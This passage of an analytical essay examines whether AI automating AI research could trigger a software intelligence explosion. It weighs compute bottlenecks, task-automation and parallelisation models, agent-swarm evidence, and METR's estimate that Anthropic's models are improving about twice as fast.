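Cunningham and colleagues call the study's findings inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. The study is more useful for showing that the disagreement is about whether experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. If they do, a fixed stock of chips is a much tighter limit.

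### A check against the past

One reader of Davidson's essay tested the ceiling model against the history of AI. In the 13 years after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, compute for experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude and research labour by three or four. If the two inputs are equally important today and ρ is −0.4, compute must have been so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only about 1%. This is hard to believe, because a few people with good ideas had just transformed the field.

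If compute and labour were instead equally important in 2012, labour would be the scarce input now, and doubling today's compute would speed up progress by about 1%. AI companies keep spending enormous sums on chips, which fits badly with such a low ceiling on how much compute alone can speed up progress. Davidson replied that this argument had moved his estimate of ρ closer to zero.

He also pointed out that the argument is weaker if what matters is the number of experiments companies can run near the frontier. Leading training runs have grown at least as fast as companies' total compute, so that number has probably stayed the same or fallen. Labour has grown perhaps tenfold relative to the number of such experiments, after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. Extra researchers are clearly still useful, but after a change of that size they would be useful even at ρ = −0.4.

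### Can small experiments replace large ones?

Davidson uses the same history to argue against the frontier version, in which progress depends on frontier-sized experiments. The world can run fewer of these experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of AI chips. If progress depended on them, it should have slowed down, but it hasn't.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, replies that "small" experiments have become much larger. A test on a few hundred Nvidia H100 chips is small beside a leading training run, but it uses far more compute than researchers had a few years ago. Tests of this size may be large enough to show which ideas will work at the frontier. If so, researchers have kept up their pace partly because their experiments kept growing, and that growth would end on a fixed stock of chips. But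 the laboratory could still run tests of the size it already had, so this is a reason to expect slower progress rather than a sudden stop.

The discussion thread *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* points out that compute is a hard bottleneck only if, below some size, an experiment that is ten times smaller teaches researchers about ten times less. If it taught them half as much, they could run ten small experiments instead of one large one and learn up to five times as much. The sceptic's best answer is that ten small experiments may all give the same wrong answer, particularly about innovations that help only at scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this as a compute bottleneck. Kaplan's recipe for choosing model size was a mistake of this kind.

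Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and that more research could plausibly improve the methods. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a laboratory that can learn from runs a thousand times smaller than frontier runs gets a thousand times as many useful experiments, but that number is still fixed. To get past that limit, its researchers would have to keep learning to extrapolate further.

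### Stretching the same chips

Davidson's reply about software efficiency seems the strongest. When training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. If software efficiency A stretches the compute for experiments as well as the compute that runs AI researchers, Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = δA^(1−β)F(AK, AL)^λ,

where F is the production function and K and L are the amounts at the start. Doubling both inputs doubles F, so F(AK, AL) equals A × F(K, L), and the speed of progress is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). This is the same power of A as in the model without any need for experiments. Progress therefore accelerates whenever r exceeds 1, even if labour and compute are perfect complements.

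This result holds only if the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the compute needed per AI researcher. More efficient inference, for instance, adds AI researchers without reducing the compute a training experiment needs. If labour and experiments are perfect complements and the number of experiments rises only with the square root of A, r has to exceed 2.

In Whitfill and Wu's frontier version, the benefit disappears. A developer that uses better algorithms to train a stronger model on the same chips also needs stronger models for its experiments, and the two effects cancel out. The developer could avoid this for a while by testing ideas on models only as capable as last year's, which take less and less compute to train, but it would be relying on the results also applying to the stronger models it wanted to build.

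### Choosing better experiments

More capable researchers can also learn more from each experiment. If they need half as many experiments, they have in effect doubled the laboratory's experimental compute. Unlike adding researchers, this raises the limit that compute puts on progress.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose and interpret experiments on eight AI research tasks. The same second AI wrote the code for every participant, and each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt became the standard for comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 could reach the lower of its own and the expert's final scores with 2.3 times less compute than the expert (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' compute advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared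 with every 14 months before.

If that trend continued for a year, the advantage would grow 16-fold, far more than companies' chip stocks grow in a year. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of the compute they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. Models are reaching expert-level results much sooner, but they are not surpassing them at the same rate.

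The tasks also came with a quick and reliable score, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's advantage fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks this could be chance. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the human ones, so this may reflect the tasks more than any weakness of the models.

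Researchers could run fewer experiments if they could predict the results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models' errors were about halfway between those of a naive guess, which repeats the previous score, and the minimum that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would not close 90% of that gap until around October 2030.

Some savings are available sooner because AI agents still waste compute when they do research. One agent in *ComputeWise* (2026) kept its simulated chips 93% busy but took 19 hours to do work that a careful schedule finishes in four. The study included only tasks on which agents persistently wasted time, so it doesn't show how common such waste is. Removing the waste would make that run almost five times faster, but a laboratory can make this kind of gain only once.

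### What would decide it

In 2025, Davidson estimated a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defined such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, with no added hardware. He thought the bottleneck would probably matter little until AI labour exceeded the human contribution by several orders of magnitude.

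Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive, so they also suggest using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would be cheap, but it couldn't reveal a limit that appears only with far more labour, because doubling labour has almost the same effect whether ρ is 0 or −0.2. With a thousand times the labour and the same compute, progress would be 32 times as fast at ρ = 0, ten times at −0.2 and twice at −1. Only AI could supply that much labour, so a company could give the same number of chips to groups of ten, a thousand and ten thousand AI researchers, then test each group's best ideas in a large training run.

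Laboratories that are short of chips give outsiders some evidence. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) suggests checking whether software progress comes mostly from companies with a lot of compute. DeepSeek, which US export controls had cut off from the best chips, trained its 671-billion-parameter V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. Josephson attributes the difference to better algorithms, but notes that the most valuable ones work best at large scale. The 2.8 million hours also cover only the final run, and DeepSeek could build on research that others had tested on their own chips and published. A fairer comparison would count all the compute behind each innovation, including failed experiments, and check whether laboratories with few chips per researcher still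 make more discoveries when they hire more people.

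## Tasks AI cannot do, and the limits of many agents working at once

Even a laboratory with enough chips for all its experiments could be held up by work that only people can do. As with the bottlenecks in Thorstad's objection, if AI did nine-tenths of the research instantly, the whole would be at most ten times faster, because people would still have to do the remaining tenth. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol. Tasks that technology doesn't speed up take a growing share of the total effort until they limit the overall speed.

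But the human share of the work can keep shrinking. If AI takes over half of what remains every year, the ceiling on research speed doubles every year, even though AI never learns to do everything. The important question is therefore how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that bottlenecks in the whole economy don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In the paper's simulation, growth reaches a singularity within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulation lets higher output pay for more research, so it doesn't forecast what software could do alone.

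### Capability and efficiency

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI works out how fast AI would have to take over human tasks. The paper starts from an objection to models like Jones's, which add all research labour into a single total. If labour simply adds up, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. Likewise, if no copy of an AI can do a certain part of the research, a million copies can't do it either.

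His model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work each unit of inference compute does on those tasks. The number of human researchers, L, and the stock of chips stay fixed, so the total supply of AI labour, X, grows only when efficiency does. People and AI are interchangeable on the tasks AI can do, but research tasks are complements to one another, with an elasticity of substitution, σ, below 1.

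Two limits follow. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

because people still have to do the remaining tasks. And however capable the AI is, output can't exceed L + X, the total labour available. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ, his formula gives these outputs, as multiples of what the human staff would produce alone:

| AI labour, relative to the human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
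| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 | 134,000 |

Large gains in output require AI to become both more capable and more efficient. If AI can do only half the tasks, making it ten times more efficient raises output from 4.3 to 5.5. If the laboratory has only ten times as much AI labour as human labour, teaching the AI to do 99% of tasks instead of 90% raises output very little, because the same AI labour is spread over more tasks.

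To find out whether progress keeps accelerating, Tadepalli puts research output into Jones's equation, where β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ is the penalty for duplicated work. As the level of technology A rises, efficiency grows in proportion to A^η and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). A software intelligence explosion then happens if, and only if,

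λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β.

The first condition requires efficiency to more than double whenever cumulative research effort doubles, and the second requires the same of the ceiling set by the human tasks. Tadepalli turns the conditions into two numbers that must both exceed 1: the efficiency returns, λη/β, and the capability returns, λμ/((1 − σ)β). The efficiency returns are the same quantity as r, applied to the compute needed to run models.

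If AI efficiency improves fast enough but capability does not, research slows because it is limited by the work humans must still do. If capability improves fast enough but efficiency does not, the laboratory has too few AI researchers to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they add AI researchers when the number of chips is fixed. When both efficiency and capability improve fast enough, his equations reach infinity at a finite date, even though AI never automates all of the research.

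### From task length to the share of research AI can do

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli can't observe capability directly. Anthropic has come closest to compiling one. It sorted its model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only the totals.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead. He assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. He also assumes that researchers' hours follow a Pareto distribution across task lengths, so the share of hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k) once T is large enough. METR's records of how long people took on its test tasks give a k of 1.31, which means that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work.

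The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Using an estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more training compute. At this rate, better software alone would take over about 69% of the remaining human work each year. Staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year over a similar period. These figures imply capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22.

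The central estimate seems to be well above the threshold, but it depends on very little data about long tasks. Only 15 of the tasks used to estimate k took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Fitting the curve only to tasks longer than an hour lowers k to 0.52, which reduces the capability returns to about 1.4. Nobody has measured σ for AI research. If σ is zero, meaning tasks can't substitute for each other at all, the returns fall to about 1.35. Either change alone leaves the returns above the threshold, but both together reduce them to about 0.5.

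Task length may also be a poor guide to which work AI can do. METR's tasks are clearly scoped, automatically scored and require little outside context. An experienced researcher might need only an hour to decide which of three projects should get the next month of computing time, yet a model that can complete programming tasks that take people twelve hours might decide badly. If such decisions make up a fixed share of research, a longer time horizon won't remove them, and they will eventually limit progress.

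### Efficiency as the likelier bottleneck

Tadepalli's central estimate of the efficiency returns is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate is close to 1 because efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, barely faster than the number of research staff.

Tadepalli calculates the growth rate for efficiency as a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the fall in the price of running open-weight models that reach a given score on graduate-level science questions. This price fell about 3.2-fold a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. The other half is divided equally among the 2024 estimate by Ho's team for language models, a similar one for computer vision, and the part of the Gundlach team's gain that doesn't depend on scale, which is only about 9% a year. The efficiency returns would be 1.36 if Tadepalli had used only the price estimate,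 which is closest to what he needs for his model, and 0.8 if he had counted experimental compute as part of research effort. So even the central estimate could reasonably be on either side of the threshold.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each time drawing the inputs at random from their plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, only the capability condition held, so too little growth in efficiency prevented an explosion. In 7%, only the efficiency condition held, and in the remaining 7%, neither did. The median capability returns were 2.01, lower than the central estimate, because the ranges for k and σ extend further below their central values than above them. Efficiency was still the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations.

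The growth rate of efficiency is the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion happens. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing the other five inputs would together remove 24%. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the slowest fifth.

Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure depends on the ranges he chose, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out compute for training and experiments. Its chips only run AI researchers, so it can't show whether those researchers would have enough compute to test their ideas. Including this limit would make an explosion less likely.

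Tadepalli's model also leaves out superhuman judgement, an omission that works in the opposite direction. In the model, an AI far better than any person at choosing research directions would be only a more efficient worker on that task. The model therefore lets many mediocre attempts at a task replace one brilliant attempt, an assumption Tadepalli rejects for research as a whole. Some forecasts of an explosion rely heavily on superhuman judgement, so the model can't test them.

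### Dividing research among many agents

Tadepalli's model, like Jones's, assumes that a laboratory can always speed up research by adding enough workers to the tasks those workers can do. Phil Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), using the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, and each round depends on the one before. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to build it first.

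Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology. They include anything that helps researchers to divide up work, carry it out at the same time and combine the results. In his model, effective research is whichever is smaller: the research labour available, R, or the amount that current tools can put to use at once, P. In Jones's equation, this gives

dA/dt = δ × min(R, P)^λ × A^(1−β).

Suppose that r is 1.5 and λ is 1, and that every doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Because ideas get harder to find, the laboratory needs 59% more effective research after each doubling to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. If P also doubles each time, tools never hold the researchers back, and each doubling of efficiency takes 21% less time than the last. If P rises by 70%, each doubling eventually takes only about 7% less time, so the explosion still happens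 but more slowly. If P rises by 59%, efficiency grows exponentially, at a constant rate. If P rises by only 40%, each doubling takes about 13% longer than the last. Trammell describes the first three of these cases.

In this model, an r above 1 is therefore necessary but no longer sufficient for an explosion on fixed chips. Trammell thinks human research was usually limited by the number of researchers rather than by how far the work could be divided, so past data can't provide an estimate of the second limit. He still expects that automating research would probably lead to a technological explosion, but he considers the usual evidence for one, and especially for its date, incomplete.

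A laboratory could not realistically get enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and pick the best result. Trammell points out that even if each parameter could take only two values, a model with ten trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. With today's technology, a device that stored them all would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. So researchers have to choose what to try, and the best choice often depends on earlier results.

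Agents also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine their discoveries. AI has some advantages over people here, because new copies can start with everything the others know and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell thinks this could cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. After that, P would still have to rise as the number of agents grew.

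Copies of one model also tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, since a model is much easier to retrain than a brain.

### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects these losses to dominate. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he argues that an explosion requires a closed loop in which each model improves the next by more than it was itself improved, without growing friction. He agrees that AI will become central to AI development and that 2026 will bring a big step forward. But he expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, because adding compute and agents also adds loss and repetition.

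Some of Lambert's reasons concern work AI can't yet do. Agents are good at improving one measurable result, such as a model's loss, whereas the best researchers get many ideas to work together. Lambert estimates that the last 1–3% of performance accounts for more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training. He also recalls that AutoML, software that automatically searched for better model designs and settings, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job. This is a useful warning about hype, but today's agents can read papers, write new code and diagnose failed runs, which AutoML couldn't do.

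The biggest obstacle Lambert identifies in *Lossy self-improvement* is that a company can't direct 10,000 AI workers at a single problem. He imagines a researcher who gains a lot by moving from writing code by hand to supervising three or four agents. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40 agents, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. He predicts that AI managers will soon have the same difficulty. He also expects human leaders to keep limiting resources, since no company will give its models full control of billions of dollars' worth of research compute.

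Lambert's evidence is mainly his experience of training models. This is good evidence about research in early 2026, when people assigned most of the work, but much weaker evidence about a laboratory where AI makes the assignments. He also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that science gets harder as it advances, supported by the finding that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patent counts are a poor measure of technological progress, which continued rapidly long after 1900.

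### What swarms of agents have added

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, tries to quantify the losses. He accepts that a large group of agents working in parallel can solve many problems faster, but argues that extra agents do much less to help AI solve harder problems, and that the gains may stop altogether. He compares the measured gains from up to 100 agents with those assumed in models that predict an intelligence explosion. When he extends both curves to a billion agents, they differ by orders of magnitude.

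Naam cites figures from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If the relationship were a power law, ten times the tokens would bring only about 25% more experiments. But the number of experiments also depends on how many chips are free to run them, which extra tokens don't change, so the small increase may reflect a shortage of experimental compute more than any failure of the agents to work together. The figures also don't show whether the experiments got better.

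Ord also analysed swarms and reached a different conclusion. According to *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), he found that using ten times as many agents achieves as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. A team of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. But each member used only half as many as the single agent, so the team could in theory finish in half the time.

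These results count less against an explosion than they seem to, because the estimates of r come from the record of human research and so already include the effort that human teams waste. The estimates would be too high for AI only if agents duplicated much more work than people do. Ord had hoped to find that they did, since it would make an explosion less likely, but the swarms wasted about as much effort as human teams.

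Naam and Ord may be describing much the same pattern on different scales. Suppose that giving one agent ten times the tokens raises its test score by five points. By Ord's estimate, using ten agents instead would raise the score by about 2.4 to 3.5 points, and the next gain of that size would take a hundred agents. A graph of score against the number of agents would soon look almost flat. But in terms of work, those hundred agents would be worth 9 to 25 times as much as one agent. The self-improvement loop depends on how much useful research the agents do, which a test score doesn't measure directly. Ord's rule has no ceiling, so it can't be trusted for a billion agents any more than Naam's extrapolation can.

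How well a team of agents performs also depends on the task. The Chinese technology site Huxiu's *GraphWorkflow 提速 62.5% 后，Agent 蜂群真正要解决的是组织问题* (2026) describes a study in which teams of agents did 80.8% better than a single agent on some tasks and 70% worse on others. Teams were much less likely to help once a single agent could succeed about 45% of the time. Agents working independently amplified errors by up to 17.2 times, compared with about 4.4 times when a central agent checked the work.

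Naam admits that he has less experimental data than he would like. In his introduction to the essay, Noah Smith mentions a possible counterexample, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem (a famous question about the equations of fluid flow), which is widely credited to a large swarm of agents. If that is right, swarms can contribute to solving very hard problems, but one success doesn't show how much a smaller team of the same agents would have achieved.

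### Can AI learn to coordinate?

Sceptics mostly extrapolate from today's methods of organising agents, which are new and improving. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* noted that many teams of agents relied on elaborate written instructions, and predicted that developers would instead train models to cooperate. Reinforcement learning makes this plausible, because a developer can reward a whole team for its result and let the agents learn to divide the work.

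The management scholar Ethan Mollick had expected people to need time to learn how to organise agents, much as they do when building a company. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) concedes that he was wrong and that organising work is "just one more thing AI can learn to do". This is a strong reply to Lambert's example of a researcher who runs out of tasks to hand out, because an AI manager can hand them out instead, but it is a weaker reply to Trammell, who already assumes that coordination will improve. In his model, coordination has to improve fast enough to keep up with a population of agents that might double every few months. Even well-coordinated agents can't run the steps of an experiment in parallel when each step depends on the last.

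Trammell proposes measuring this with the NanoGPT speedrun or a similar problem. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of agents the same fixed period to work on it, and record the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much that size changes. The fixed period is important because the remaining improvements would get harder to find over a longer one, and researchers could mistake this for poor coordination.

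## How strong the loop is now

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the strength of the whole loop by multiplying the available estimates for its links. They found that AI was probably not yet helping AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself, though the help was growing. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI caused most of the speedup. These findings are compatible because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the speed of progress.

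### Multiplying the links

One of the calculation's three factors is r, the return to software research. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year, as Ho's team estimated, and that research effort also triples, because staff and experimental compute have both grown about that fast. This makes r equal to 1.

The strength of the loop also depends on how much capability rises when software improves. Across AI models, the ECI rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute (about 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute). Cunningham and colleagues assume that a gain in software efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute.

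The last factor, x, is how much each extra ECI point adds to research effort. The loop sustains itself if

1 × x × 6.5 > 1,

so x has to exceed 0.154. Each point must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching between them had raised its research productivity by 15%. (Measuring capability on another scale would change two of the factors but not their product.)

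Nobody has measured x directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly from a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside the company's coding agent in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any benefit from AI. The two models are 16 points apart. If each point multiplies productivity by the same amount, a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. That makes x equal to (ln 4)/16, or about 0.087, and multiplying by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.56.

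Based on these figures, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs. The engineers' productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

### The weakest inputs

Changing one input at a time shows how little the result can bear:

| Change | Loop strength (above 1 is self-sustaining) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.56 |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.18 |
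| The true productivity gain was twofold | 0.28 |
| Software improves half as fast when training compute is fixed | 0.28 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to human work, a third of research effort | 0.19 |

The productivity gain is the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for this link and that the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, so they treat 9% as generous. The 9% estimate also mixes two models, since the survey was released with Mythos Preview but the 16 points run to Opus 4.8.

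The growth rate of software efficiency matters just as much and could reverse the conclusion. Ho's current best guess, tenfold a year, would put the loop above the threshold with the other inputs unchanged. But research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI labour is now a significant part of research effort, total effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, and the return to research is lower unless software efficiency has also been growing faster.

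An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose the first eight points made research 1.25 times as productive and the last eight made it 3.2 times as productive, for the same fourfold total. The strength of the loop over the last eight points would then be 0.95. Cunningham and colleagues expect recent points to be worth more, noting that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

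The calculation leaves out the loop through revenue and new chips, which would add to the total but works more slowly.

### Why Naam finds a much weaker loop

In an essay published the same month, Naam concluded that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger, whereas a strength of 0.56 needs to rise only 1.8-fold to reach 1. His chart of the loop cites the model of Cunningham and colleagues, so the difference must come from the inputs.

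A second method in their paper for estimating x can produce a shortfall as large as Naam's. Suppose a company divides its research budget among people, experiments and running AI researchers to get the most for its money. We can then infer how much AI researchers contribute at the margin from the share of the budget spent on them. If that share is a tenth, 10% more AI labour raises research effort by about 1%. Older estimates of how developers can trade training compute against inference compute imply that one extra ECI point is equivalent to 15–30% more AI labour. One point would therefore raise research effort by only 1.5–3%. Multiplying by 6.5 gives a loop strength between 0.10 and 0.20, which is five to ten times too weak.

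The 15–30% figure comes from dividing the results of two separate studies, which used different tasks and older models, and no company has disclosed how much of its research budget goes on running AI. The method also assumes that companies already spend the right amount on running AI. A company that raises the share of compute for its coding models 100-fold in six months was probably spending far too little on them at the start, so its earlier spending would have understated their value.

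The share of the research budget spent running AI researchers is also changing. If one ECI point is worth 30% more AI labour, the loop reaches the threshold when that share is about half, but if a point is worth only 15% more, the loop stays just short of the threshold even at 100%.

Naam also argues that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, that companies may need better AI just to maintain it, and that AI progress shows no sign of running away. METR's findings at Anthropic have since weakened the last argument, though a doubling does not amount to runaway progress. His point about maintaining the pace is stronger, because as ideas get harder to find, AI can do a growing amount of useful research without progress speeding up. Naam writes that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and asks for better data.

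### What companies report about themselves

Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI and that this is speeding up its work. It adds that no system can yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that reaching that point isn't inevitable.

According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for the 2025 models.

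These figures are good evidence that the models have improved, but they don't translate directly into faster research. Engineers have already optimised the code they use for large training runs, so a 52-fold speed-up on a test doesn't mean Anthropic can train its next model 52 times as fast. Tom's Hardware also notes that nobody has audited the figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to sell shares.

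OpenAI's 100-fold increase in spending shows that its researchers find coding models worth a lot of scarce compute, but it doesn't measure how much more research they get done.

Asking the researchers is more direct, but they tend to overstate the benefit, partly because they confuse working faster with producing more value. In a METR (2026) survey of technical workers published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. A researcher might use AI to draw twenty charts in the time two used to take, even though only three are worth having.

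A fourfold productivity gain is also hard to imagine. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks whether Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff could do everything four times as fast, including meetings, reading and thinking. The post calls this very unlikely for the models of the time. METR (2026) raised more basic objections to the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its small sample, the framing of its questions, and earlier research showing that people judge such gains badly.

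Randomised trials ought to give a better answer, but they have become difficult to run. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower in early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that when METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people most helped by AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the new trial would underestimate AI's benefits. Timing the work was unreliable too, because some participants ran several agents at once.

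AI can speed up coding without raising a company's software output as much. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made programmers more productive at coding, but output rose by less. Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed revision. The companies were ordinary software producers, but human code review has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

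Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer probably overstates the productivity gain, but Kwa (2026) argues that it still implies researchers' effective output has more than doubled. In one standard economic model, if coding counts for a third of the work, eight times the code multiplies total output by the cube root of eight, which is two. If coding counts for half, output rises 2.8-fold. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful when AI can write long programs so easily. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

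### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving and then investigated why. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's impression of their own productivity.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data, but paid it nothing. The lack of payment partly counters Salvaggio's description of the study as commissioned by Anthropic, but he is right that the study came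 out at a sensitive time, two weeks before the company planned to start selling shares at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion.

The main measurement used Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, but that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising.

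Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once the data included Anthropic's recent internal models. Based on public models alone, someone could argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR gave two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its later progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own trend is the better guide. The public data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

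METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. But METR thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

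Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR had the right to disclose the removals. METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated reason of not helping other AI developers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the missing parts include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Even the full evidence wasn't conclusive, since METR says much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations.

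METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic removed the analysis behind this conclusion. Outsiders therefore can't check, for example, how METR weighed a shortage of experimental compute. Even a temporary acceleration might show no obvious bottleneck until shortly before it ended.

Anthropic was more definite in public than in private about how much AI was speeding up research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure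 exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

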